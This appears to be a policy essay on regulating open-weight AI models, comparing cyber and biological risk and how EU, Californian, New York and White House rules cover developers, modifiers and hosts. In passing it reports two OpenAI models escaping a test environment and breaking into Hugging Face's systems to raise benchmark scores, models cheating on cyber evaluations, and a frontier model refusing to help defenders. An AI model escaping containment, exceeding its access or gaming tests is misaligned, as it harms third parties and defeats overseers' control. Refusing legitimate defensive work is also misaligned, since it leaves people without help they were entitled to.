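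Governments can therefore give defenders more time without restricting open models, by making closed developers report such abilities quickly and by getting the models to defenders early. Some restrictions instead leave defenders with less time. Martin reports that in June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos. Under an order like that, defenders in other countries get little more than a warning before an open model catches up, and that open model may be the first equally strong one they can use.

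A steady lag between closed and open models can also hide a growing danger, because the lag measures time and not ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, which is within the July range. But closed models made unusually large advances in the spring of 2026, and open models have now made the same advances after the usual delay.

The next advance in open models may be larger. Two of OpenAI's closed models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, have already broken into Zero Energy, the network that neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match today's best closed models in 2027. If it is right, organisations with well-secured networks have about a year or less before anyone can download a model with that ability.

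These figures all concern cyberattacks, and AISI warns against applying them to other capabilities. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* used outside data to put the lag in general capability at four to eight months in late 2025. Legislators who want to tie a duty to the lag would do better to have an agency measure it regularly for each danger than to write a fixed number of months into the law.

### The problem of a rising baseline

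Marginal risk has a weakness as a legal test. Each new model raises the baseline for the next one, so a series of releases could all pass while the total danger grows. Suppose a regulator treats any release as harmless if it is less than 10% more capable than the best model already available, and each new model is 8% more capable than the last. After nine releases, all of which pass, the freely available capability has doubled.

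The marginal comparison is still the right way to decide whether to block a single release. But the regulator also needs a fixed baseline, such as what people could do with freely available models on a given date, to measure the total change since then. When that total passes a limit, it may be sensible to strengthen defences, because no single release is responsible and nobody can recall the earlier ones.

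Even for a single release, the added risk depends on the baseline. Kimi K3.1 Pro added nothing new to the closed frontier, since Mythos 5 had the same ability months earlier, but it was the first model with that ability that anyone could download. Comparing it with other downloadable models is closer to what an attacker experiences. AISI's staff had switched off Mythos 5's safeguards for the test, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released, refused none of the tasks. A criminal who asks Mythos 5 for help faces Anthropic's access limits and monitoring, and can avoid both by downloading Kimi.

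Kapoor and colleagues allow either baseline but warn assessors not to assume that a closed model's safeguards work. The fair comparison is with the closed model as criminals can use it, including any ways they have found around its safeguards.

Tse and colleagues' framework for open-weight developers would reserve the most intensive testing, outside audits and monitoring for open releases that exceed the closed frontier. Read literally, this rule would have exempted Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it would exempt any open model that always stayed a few months behind the closed frontier. It would be better to apply the heaviest duties to a model that exceeds every other open model in a dangerous ability.

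Tse and colleagues recognise that a comparison on release day cannot determine how much harm will follow. People may fine-tune the model later, and stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if a model's safeguards are weak, as with DeepSeek R1. They therefore propose explicit triggers for evaluating a model again. Retesting is easiest for a government institute, which can test a published model whenever better tools appear, even without its developer's cooperation.

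### From test scores to real attacks

Another objection is that breaking into a test network is not the same as harming anyone. The networks in AISI's tests have no staff or automated systems trying to stop the intruder, and the tests don't penalize a model for setting off an alarm. Every network except Zero Energy contains a deliberate route in. UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks when someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

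Test scores can also overstate or understate what a model can do. AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations, so some successes may reflect a shortcut rather than the skill being tested. But AISI made no special effort to maximise the performance of the open models in its July comparison, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. A determined group could also fine-tune a model for the task, as OpenAI's staff did when they tested gpt-oss.

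Evidence from real attacks would be better, but showing that attackers used an AI model is not enough to show marginal risk. Investigators would also need to know that the model was open, that a closed one would not have worked as well, and that the attackers did more damage than they would have without the open model. The cyber cases so far have not established all of this.

Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports a claim by TeamT5, a Taiwanese security research firm, that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work and for writing malicious software. But the firm's researchers could not always tell which model the groups used, and groups that adopt AI may also be expanding for other reasons.

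A July case is better documented. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks traced a campaign against organisations in three countries to one Chinese-speaking operator, who had connected a DeepSeek model to open-source agent software. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the campaign had limited impact and fully compromised none of its intended targets. The agent's own attempts to break in failed, and any success the operator had came from working by hand. The researchers were more concerned that the operator kept improving the tools. The case does not show that open release made the difference, because the operator also tried closed products from Anthropic and OpenAI, and DeepSeek sells online access to its models as well as publishing the weights.

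The clearest evidence of harm comes from image models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual abuse images of children. Openness matters here because offenders need to retrain the model and run it where no company can see. These models are often small, so a duty that applies only above a high compute threshold would miss the best-documented misuse of open AI. Kapoor and colleagues thought it impractical to stop the spread of the general models, but feasible and justified to act against the distribution of versions made specifically for abuse. This suggests placing duties on hosts and modifiers more than on the original developers.

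Open-weight models have also been used for defense. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently looking for information that would improve their scores on a cybersecurity benchmark. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and said no customer data had been compromised, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026). Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to investigate and contain the breach after a commercial frontier model refused to help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026).

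GLM-5.2 was then the most capable open model in AISI's cyber tests, so Hugging Face needed the same ability that counted as a risk in those tests. The incident also supports Kapoor and colleagues' doubt about closed models, whose safeguards may block defenders as well as attackers. However, it is only one case, and closed providers could remove much of the problem by giving vetted security teams a version that refuses less. A method that begins with a malicious user also wouldn't cover this incident, because the intruders were closed models that nobody had told to attack.

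### Biological risk

Open models were close to the frontier earlier in biology than in cyberattack. When OpenAI tested its open-weight gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recounts.

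These results illustrate the rising baseline. gpt-oss-120b added little risk by the marginal test because similar open models already existed. But several freely available models were approaching expert level, measured against a fixed standard, in a field where one successful attack could kill a great many people.

It is less certain whether such knowledge would help anyone make a weapon. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 in which a language model did not significantly improve people's access to the relevant information compared with the internet alone. They add that information may not be the main obstacle to making a weapon, and that controls on later stages of the process might be more effective.

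Both studies used much weaker models than today's. By late 2025, according to AISI, the best models outperformed PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Such practical help is harder to find with a search engine than facts are. But these tests measure the quality of advice, and a person who gets good advice may lack the materials or manual skill to use it. A more direct measurement would be to give one group of novices an open model with its safeguards removed and another group only the internet, then compare how well they carry out harmless laboratory tasks that need the same skills.

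Developers may also be able to leave dangerous material out of the training data, though this may work less well for cyberattack than for biology. Casper and colleagues report that it substantially reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology in several experiments, although one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. They consider it an open question whether the approach can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

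## Deciding which models and projects a rule covers

Existing rules use some mix of five tests to determine which models and developers they cover: the model's licence, its training compute, its measured capability, the developer's revenue and the developer's nationality. Depending on the tests chosen, a model subject to the full set of duties in Europe can be subject to none in California, New York or Washington.

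Three imaginary projects show how much training compute and cost can differ. Compute in FLOP is about six times the number of parameters used for each token times the number of training tokens. The costs are for the final training run, assuming a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A group of volunteers trains a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, which takes about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP and costs about $120,000. A nonprofit trains one with 32 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.15 × 10^24 FLOP and costs about $1.6 million. A company trains one that uses 50 billion parameters for each token, on 36 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP and costs about $15 million.

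All three developers publish their weights under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no limits on use. They also describe each model's architecture, explain how to run it and charge nothing for it. The company is American and earns more than $500 million a year.

### Which models the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act places duties on the developers of general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. Because this ability is hard to check, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb: a model probably qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose training compute because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that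 developers can readily estimate, but it concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability.

The rule of thumb has exceptions. The Act does not cover a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech or forecast the weather, because those tasks are narrow, but it does cover a model below the threshold that is unusually versatile.

The volunteers' model falls just short of 10^23 FLOP, and training it on another 400 billion tokens would put it over the threshold. The Commission had models like this one in mind when it revised the threshold after a public consultation. It made the change because the examples below 10^23 FLOP were models that academic groups and research nonprofits had trained purely for research, and it judged these unrepresentative of what the Act should cover.

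But according to one of the Act's recitals (explanatory passages that precede the articles), a model with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general-purpose, and the volunteers' model has seven billion. Meta's Llama 2 7B, a general language model from 2023, had the same number of parameters and was trained on the same number of tokens. The volunteers can also argue that the Act concerns models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, even if free of charge. Neither argument is guaranteed to succeed, because the guidelines do not bind the courts.

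### What the Act waives for open models

The nonprofit's model is well above 10^23 FLOP, but its developer can still avoid several duties. Article 53(2) waives documentation requirements for open-source models, and Article 54 contains a similar waiver. The table below comes from the European Commission's published answers on the guidelines, which explain this result.

| Duty | Open model that meets the conditions | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
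|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities, Article 53(1)(a) | Waived | Applies |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model, Article 53(1)(b) | Waived | Applies |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, Article 53(1)(c) | Applies | Applies |
| Publish a summary of the training content, Article 53(1)(d) | Applies | Applies |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere, Article 54 | Waived | Applies |
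| Evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, Article 55 | Does not apply | Applies |

The two remaining duties concern training data, which outsiders cannot recover from the weights. A copyright policy must include a way to identify and respect rights holders' opt-outs from having their work used. The summary of training data must be detailed enough to be useful, and developers must fill in the Commission's template.

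The Commission justifies the waivers on the grounds that open release supports research and already provides transparency. That is persuasive for the nonprofit if it publishes its code and training records, but less so for the many open-weight developers who, as Islam and Zaman found, document little of their training. The documentation that the Act waives covers the training process, testing, computing resources and energy consumption, most of which a user cannot determine from the weights.

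A developer must meet three conditions to benefit:

- The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model. Under the guidelines, a restriction to research or non-commercial use disqualifies it, and so does a restriction that depends on the user's size. Meta's Llama licences fail for this reason, because they require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission.
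- The developer must not make money from the model. A recital counts paid technical support and related services as well as a price for the model itself. It also counts the use of people's personal data, except to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Uploading the model to a public host does not count as making money.
- The developer must publish the weights, a description of the architecture and information on how to use the model.

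The nonprofit meets all three conditions. If it later sold support to pay its staff, it would need legal advice before relying on the waivers. None of the conditions requires a developer to release the training code or the "data information" in the Open Source Initiative's definition, so the Act's exemption for "open-source" models can cover an open-weight model with a sufficiently free licence.

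### Losing the exemption above 10^25 FLOP

The company's model exceeds 10^25 FLOP by 8%, so the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk, and the company loses the waivers whatever the model's licence. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It then has to carry out every duty in the table. One of these, protecting the model from theft, has little purpose once the company has published the weights, but it still matters during training and any staged release.

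The company can contest the presumption. Under the Act's text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, the underlying test is whether a model has capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. In late 2026, a model trained with 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP may well fail that test. If the Commission accepts this argument, the duties for systemic-risk models end when it notifies the company, which can then rely on the open-source exemption again. If it rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

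The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Without this power, the company could avoid the duties for systemic-risk models by training on 33 trillion tokens instead of 36 trillion, for a total of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, even though few users would notice the difference.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment mainly gave organisations more time to meet the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that it neither suspends nor defers the duties on general-purpose models. The amendment also put the EU's AI Office in sole charge of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to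 CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. Neither change affects who qualifies for the open-source exemption.

The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, but developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act applies wherever the developer is based, so it doesn't matter that the company is American.

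### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has no special rule for open models, but few developers of any kind reach its threshold. The law applies above 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*).

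Revenue then determines how much a developer has to do. Any developer with a model above the threshold must publish basic information about it on release and report serious incidents. A developer that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise its assessments. Even so, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists which companies the law should cover among the choices California faces in implementing it. The paper also notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

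New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, with the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. The act takes effect in January 2027.

None of the three projects comes near the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The company's model would need more than nine times as much training compute to reach it, and the volunteers' model about 1,200 times as much. By the usual formula, a model trained on 36 trillion tokens would need about 460 billion active parameters to reach the threshold. Because only active parameters count, an open model can have a very large total number of parameters and still stay below it. The company's revenue doesn't matter here, because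 SB 53 applies the revenue test only to developers who have crossed the compute threshold.

### The White House exemption

The framework that the White House completed in August 2026 covers models based on their openness, nationality and capability, with no published compute threshold. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, describes it as a voluntary scheme for testing closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities before release. Officials expected it to matter most to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Open-weight models are exempt, including those from Nvidia, a leading American developer of such models. Executives told the newspaper that a company with a covered model would take a risk by skipping the review, particularly if safety concerns emerged later.

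Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that the framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or a national security risk, and that it explicitly places no restrictions on open models after release. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the capability threshold under the President's June order is classified, and that officials share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

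The exemption appears to stand. Officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, but they did not publicly announce such a change in the autumn. The lack of an announcement is weaker evidence than it would be for an ordinary regulation, because the White House has kept the text private and officials could have changed the scope and told only the companies concerned. The text was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared.

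The exemption must also depend on what the developer plans to do, because the framework provides for testing before release, when no model is yet open. Some developers offer a model through their own service first and publish the weights later, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. An American company that did this would have a closed model on launch day and an open one a month later. A rule that exempts open models has to specify which of those dates counts.

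### The three projects compared

| Rule | Volunteers' model (8.4 × 10^22 FLOP) | Nonprofit's model (1.15 × 10^24 FLOP) | Company's model (1.08 × 10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably outside the Act | Copyright policy and training-data summary only | All duties, unless the company successfully contests the presumption of systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | Outside | Outside | Outside, despite the company's revenue |
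| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Outside | Outside | Outside, despite the company's revenue |
| White House framework | Exempt as an open model | Exempt as an open model | Exempt as an open model; if closed, included only if its hacking abilities are state of the art |

All four rules have much the same result for the volunteers. This weakens the common complaint that frontier AI laws burden hobbyists, at least for a project that trains its own model from scratch. The EU and California each have separate rules for a volunteer who modifies someone else's large model.

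The European and American rules differ mainly over the company's model. European legislators treat it as one of the most dangerous models on the market until the company shows otherwise, while no American rule requires the company to test it. Neither result depends on what the model can do, so a company must argue that the European duties shouldn't apply even if its model is weak, and it can publish a dangerous model in California without any duty under SB 53 to assess it.

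### Restrictive licences presented as open

A licence test is easy to apply if developers use standard licences, and many do. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 61.4% had permissive open-source licences and another 17.8% had custom licences that restricted how people could use the model. Many developers call models with these custom licences open source, so an authority has to read the licence rather than rely on the label.

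Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, are harder to classify. They mostly carry the Apache 2.0 licence, but Alibaba has also published a usage policy that forbids certain uses, and neither the licence nor the models' documentation refers to it. If an authority counted the policy as part of the terms, the models might lose the EU's exemption. If it counted only the licence, Alibaba could keep the exemption while telling users that some uses are forbidden. Chae and colleagues think the licence would often override such a policy, which is a reason to consider only the licence. A legislator could settle the question by adding a sentence to the rule that says whether such policies count.

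A model can also inherit restrictions. DeepSeek released smaller models under the MIT licence, which is also permissive, but made them from other companies' models. Those companies' licence terms still apply, so someone who checked only the MIT licence would miss them.

In the sample, 15% of the models had no explicit licence. Without one, users have no clear permission to copy or alter a model, so a volunteer who forgot to choose a licence would fail a test meant to help volunteers. Authorities should let developers correct such mistakes before penalising them.

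The more serious weakness is that a licence covers what people may do with a model, not what the model can do, so it is a poor basis for waiving a risk assessment. It is a reasonable basis for waiving documentation, since it determines who can study and build on the model, but a strict test of openness can penalise cautious developers. BigScience, the research collaboration behind BLOOM, wrote a licence that prohibits certain harmful uses, which fits poorly with a requirement that anyone be free to use the model. Such prohibitions are hard to enforce against anonymous users, so they do not replace testing, but there is little reason to require more paperwork from a developer for including them.

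### Small models trained on larger models' outputs

Developers can train a small model on text generated by a larger one, a technique called distillation. The small model acquires some of the larger one's abilities at a fraction of the cost, so its training compute understates what it can do. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* gives fear of distillation as one reason leading American laboratories do not publish even their older models.

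The EU has partly anticipated this. A recital includes the generation of synthetic data in a model's cumulative training compute. But generating text is cheap compared with training the model that produces it. Suppose the volunteers had the company's model write 100 billion of their 2 trillion tokens. At two operations per active parameter for each token, this would take

2 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^11 = 10^22 FLOP.

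Their total would rise from 8.4 × 10^22 to 9.4 × 10^22 FLOP, still below the EU's threshold for general-purpose models. They would need about 160 billion generated tokens to reach it. Either way, the 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP used to make the company's model would not count towards their total, although the quality of the text they trained on depends on that compute.

Adding the larger model's full training compute would overcorrect. A student model rarely learns everything its teacher can do, yet a volunteer's model would be classified as a systemic-risk model after using a few thousand generated examples. New York's original bill was more measured. It would have covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the smaller model cost more than $5 million. Under the assumptions used here, that would exclude the volunteers and the nonprofit.

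Any such rule depends on knowing which models a developer learned from. Chae and colleagues found that developers rarely disclose this in a standard form, and outsiders cannot reliably work it out from the weights. A duty to name the models whose outputs were used in training would be a very small burden on a developer. But many closed providers forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, so disclosure would expose some developers to legal claims. Legislators should therefore expect incomplete answers.

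### Thresholds that age

The EU's figure of 10^25 FLOP reflected the state of the art when the Act came into force in 2024. California's figure of 10^26 is older, since President Biden's 2023 executive order used it. Both figures become less meaningful over time, in two opposite directions.

The growth in model size is a reason to raise a fixed compute threshold, because the threshold takes in more models that are nowhere near the frontier. The company's model, whose final training run cost perhaps $15 million, is already one of them. But better training methods and data are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute. If the compute required fell by a factor of three each year, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP in mid-2024 would take about 1.1 × 10^24 two years later, slightly less than the nonprofit used to train its model.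 That model could therefore match one that the EU presumed to pose systemic risk in 2024, yet keep its exemption from the EU AI Act in 2026.

The right correction depends on the purpose of the rule. If legislators want early warning of abilities that no model has had before, they should raise the threshold as the frontier advances. If they want to control abilities that are dangerous however common they become, such as practical help with a biological weapon, they should lower it as the cost of those abilities falls. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk refers to the most advanced models, which favours raising the threshold. Applied strictly, the definition would miss open models that trail the closed frontier, as Tse and colleagues' rule would.

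Legislators have so far left it to officials to adjust thresholds. The Commission must change the EU threshold when technology makes this necessary, and California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions each year from 2027. Regular review helps, but officials cannot know whether to raise or lower a threshold unless its purpose is stated.

### Capability, revenue and nationality

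A rule based on measured capability avoids these problems, because an evaluator directly tests what a model can do. The Commission considered it infeasible to list every capability that makes a model general-purpose, but a rule about danger needs a much shorter list. But a developer must test a model before knowing whether the law applies to it. Results near a cutoff can also depend on luck, as the UK's cyber tests showed with their small number of runs. A developer also has a reason to test less thoroughly if a high score brings duties.

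A secret threshold makes all this worse, because developers cannot plan around it and officials can hardly share classified figures with a volunteer group that works in public. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports complaints from smaller laboratories, and Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) notes that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. That distinction is sensible, because test questions lose their value if developers can train on them, but the list of abilities being tested and a rough indication of the threshold could be public.

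A developer's revenue is a good measure of whether it can pay for lawyers and auditors, but a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. At the prices assumed above, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. A laboratory with wealthy investors could pay for that before it had sold anything, and under SB 53 it would have only the lighter duties, while a large retailer that trained the same model for its own use would have the heavier ones. Revenue is therefore a better basis for deciding how much paperwork a developer must produce, or who pays for a test, than for deciding whether anyone tests the model.

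A model's country of origin has no connection with how dangerous it is, and a rule that covers only American models leaves out the Chinese ones, which Hedlin notes make up most of the capable open-weight models. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy argues that a voluntary scheme was "never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen, because it works only with companies that want to cooperate with Washington. The administration has considered other measures against Chinese models, including trade restrictions and an order that would have made American hosts guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches.

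Separate rules for each country's models also require officials to decide where a model comes from. An American startup that fine-tunes Qwen has an American product built on Chinese weights, and a project run by volunteers on several continents may have no clear nationality. The EU avoids this question because its rules depend on whether a developer supplies a model in Europe.

### Using the tests in sequence

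These weaknesses matter less if a legislator uses each test only for what it can do. Compute can be a first filter because developers can calculate it before training starts. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP, for example, would cover the nonprofit and the company but not the volunteers, who would only have to name any larger models they learned from. A short set of capability tests could then identify which models above the threshold need a full risk assessment. The licence could determine which documents the developer may skip, and revenue could determine who pays.

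Under such a rule, the nonprofit would probably have one extra task, a standard test that a government institute could run at no charge. If the test showed that its model was no better than existing open models at anything dangerous, its only remaining duties would be the copyright policy and the training-data summary. The company's model would go through the same test. If the model proved harmless, the company would be free of the duties that the EU now imposes because its training compute is 8% over the threshold. If the model proved dangerous, the company would have duties in California, where it now has none.

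Under this arrangement, the nonprofit would have to wait for an answer before publishing, a delay that the present laws mostly avoid. The authority would therefore need a short deadline, and the law would have to specify what happens if the authority misses it. Letting the developer publish after a missed deadline would protect small projects from delays by the authority. Making the developer wait would be safer for a model near the frontier, where a mistake could be much more serious.

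## Dividing duties among developers, modifiers, hosts and deployers

A law that covers a model must also specify who has to act. With a closed model, the duty usually falls on one company, but an open model may pass through several organisations that have never been in contact. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups, traces this chain from the model's provider through adapters and hosting services to the people who build applications. Tse and colleagues consider it unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open model for harmful purposes.

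Suppose a small company takes the nonprofit's model from the previous section, which has 32 billion parameters and was trained on 6 trillion tokens, and fine-tunes it on 10 billion tokens of medical text. The company uploads the result to Hugging Face, and a clinic downloads it to draft letters to patients.

### What each party knows and can change

The nonprofit knows what data it used, which tests it ran and how the model did on them, so it can meet a duty to test and document the model before release. After release, it may not know that the medical company exists. The EU's code of practice reflects this. According to Özcan and colleagues, it encourages open-weight developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and telling downstream users about risks.

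The medical company knows what it added and can compare the model before and after. This comparison matters because the nonprofit tested a model that the clinic will never run. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that the tested model and the deployed one differ more with each generation of modified versions. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents a software library for measuring and repairing such changes, says the developer who did the fine-tuning is best placed to do both. A modifier could reasonably be required to rerun the original safety tests and publish the scores from before and after its changes. This takes little work if the nonprofit has published its tests but is impossible if it hasn't, so the modifier's duty depends on the developer's duty to publish them.

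Hugging Face knows which account uploaded the files, which model the uploader named as the parent, how many people downloaded the result and who has complained about it. It cannot see what happens on the clinic's computers, but it can demand information from uploaders, attach warnings, restrict downloads or remove the files.

The clinic knows how staff use the model and whether a doctor checks each letter. It can add filters, keep logs and switch the model off. It is also the only one of the four likely to notice a letter that gives the wrong dose, so it should monitor the model in use and tell the others about failures. But it doesn't know how the model was made. The EU's open-source waiver excuses the nonprofit from preparing documentation for companies that build on its model, but the nonprofit must still publish usage information. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025),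 that information includes the model's capabilities, its limitations and technical instructions.

A clinic that fine-tuned the model on its own letters would also be a modifier. Duties therefore work better if legislators assign them by activity than by type of organisation.

### The EU's one-third rule

The EU AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", but does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes one. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, the Commission uses training compute: a modifier becomes a provider by using more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. For the nonprofit's model, the line is

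1/3 × 1.15 × 10^24 ≈ 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP,

while the medical company used

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × 10^10 ≈ 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP.

The company is therefore at about 0.5% of the threshold. The table compares its work with other ways to modify the same model, using the previous section's assumptions about computing prices.

| Modification of the 32-billion-parameter model | Training compute | Approximate cost | Share of the line |
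|---|---|---|---|
| Merging it with another model | None | Negligible | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens, which can be enough to strip out safeguards | 1.9 × 10^19 FLOP | $27 | 1/20,000 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens of medical text | 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP | $2,700 | 1/200 |
| Further training on 2 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP | $530,000 | 1 |

When a modifier retrains the whole model, the number of parameters is the same in both calculations and cancels out. The modifier then becomes a provider if it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. The Commission chose a relative threshold so that people who modify small models and large ones get equal treatment. But the rule allows more additional training on models that their developers trained for longer. If the nonprofit had used 36 trillion tokens, a modifier could add 12 trillion before becoming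 a provider, instead of 2 trillion.

If a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model. For the nonprofit's model this would be 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a tenth of the usual threshold. Modifiers therefore gain nothing by claiming ignorance, but a developer who withholds the figures can lower the threshold for everyone who builds on its model.

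A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the changes and the new training data, and its copyright policy and training-data summary need to cover only the data it added. But if the original is a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the new version poses systemic risk too, and the modifier takes on the full duties for such models. The Commission's reason is that the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen the effect of such a large modification.

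The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold and says the rule is mainly meant for the future. But even as modifiers use more computing power, the rule would miss the changes that worry people most. Removing a model's safeguards costs less than a restaurant meal for two and may change its risk far more than $500,000 of extra training in Finnish. A cheap but dangerous modification could still count as a "significant change", since one third is only an indicator. However, the Commission's published answers tell modifiers that they become providers when they exceed one third, so anyone below that threshold has good reason to think they won't be treated as a provider.

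Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must ensure that a modified model complies when the modifier stays below the threshold, as the medical company does. A legislator could fill this gap by requiring the original developer to test for cheap modifications that it can foresee, and anyone who publishes a modified version to state what they changed. Someone who deliberately removes safeguards and publishes the result could be responsible for doing so, however little compute it took.

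The guidelines can also place duties on a party with almost no means of meeting them. If a developer clearly excludes the EU market and a European company builds the model into a product anyway, the European company counts as the provider. It would have to provide a summary of training data it has never seen. The rule discourages companies from ignoring the exclusion, but it does not produce the information.

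### SB 1047 and copies outside the developer's control

California's legislators tried to divide the duties differently in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required developers of very large models to write a safety plan, test for catastrophic risks, hire an outside auditor each year and be able to shut their models down. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

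An earlier draft of California's SB 1047, like the EU's guidelines, used a fraction of the original compute to decide when a fine-tuner became responsible. Developers had to give fine-tuners enough information to work this out, which thezvi paraphrased in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* as "tell us how many flops you trained on, so we can divide by four". The version that passed, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), set fixed thresholds. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model became a developer only by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that only a person's own fine-tuning counted, because an open model might already have been fine-tuned by an unknown amount before that person downloaded it.

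A fixed amount is easier for a modifier to apply than a fraction. A volunteer needs no information from anyone else to know that she has spent less than $10 million and that the law therefore does not apply to her. But a fixed amount, like a fraction, does not cover changes that are cheap but dangerous, so SB 1047 left responsibility for those with the original developer. The developer's testing procedure had to cover "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software, and the developer had to explain how the procedure assessed the risks of later modifications.

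The clause on fine-tuned derivatives was loosely worded. It referred to computing power "not exceeding" 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million. On one reading, this excludes every version whose fine-tuning cost $10 million or less, including nearly all the versions with their safeguards removed.

The shutdown requirement alarmed open-source developers more. The earlier draft defined shutdown as stopping a model "including all copies and derivative models" on certain computers, and some people thought this could force developers to recall published weights. According to Transformer's *Wiener*, the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that the duty covered only models in the developer's possession and promised to clarify this. The final text limited shutdown to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer", and limited incident reports in the same way.

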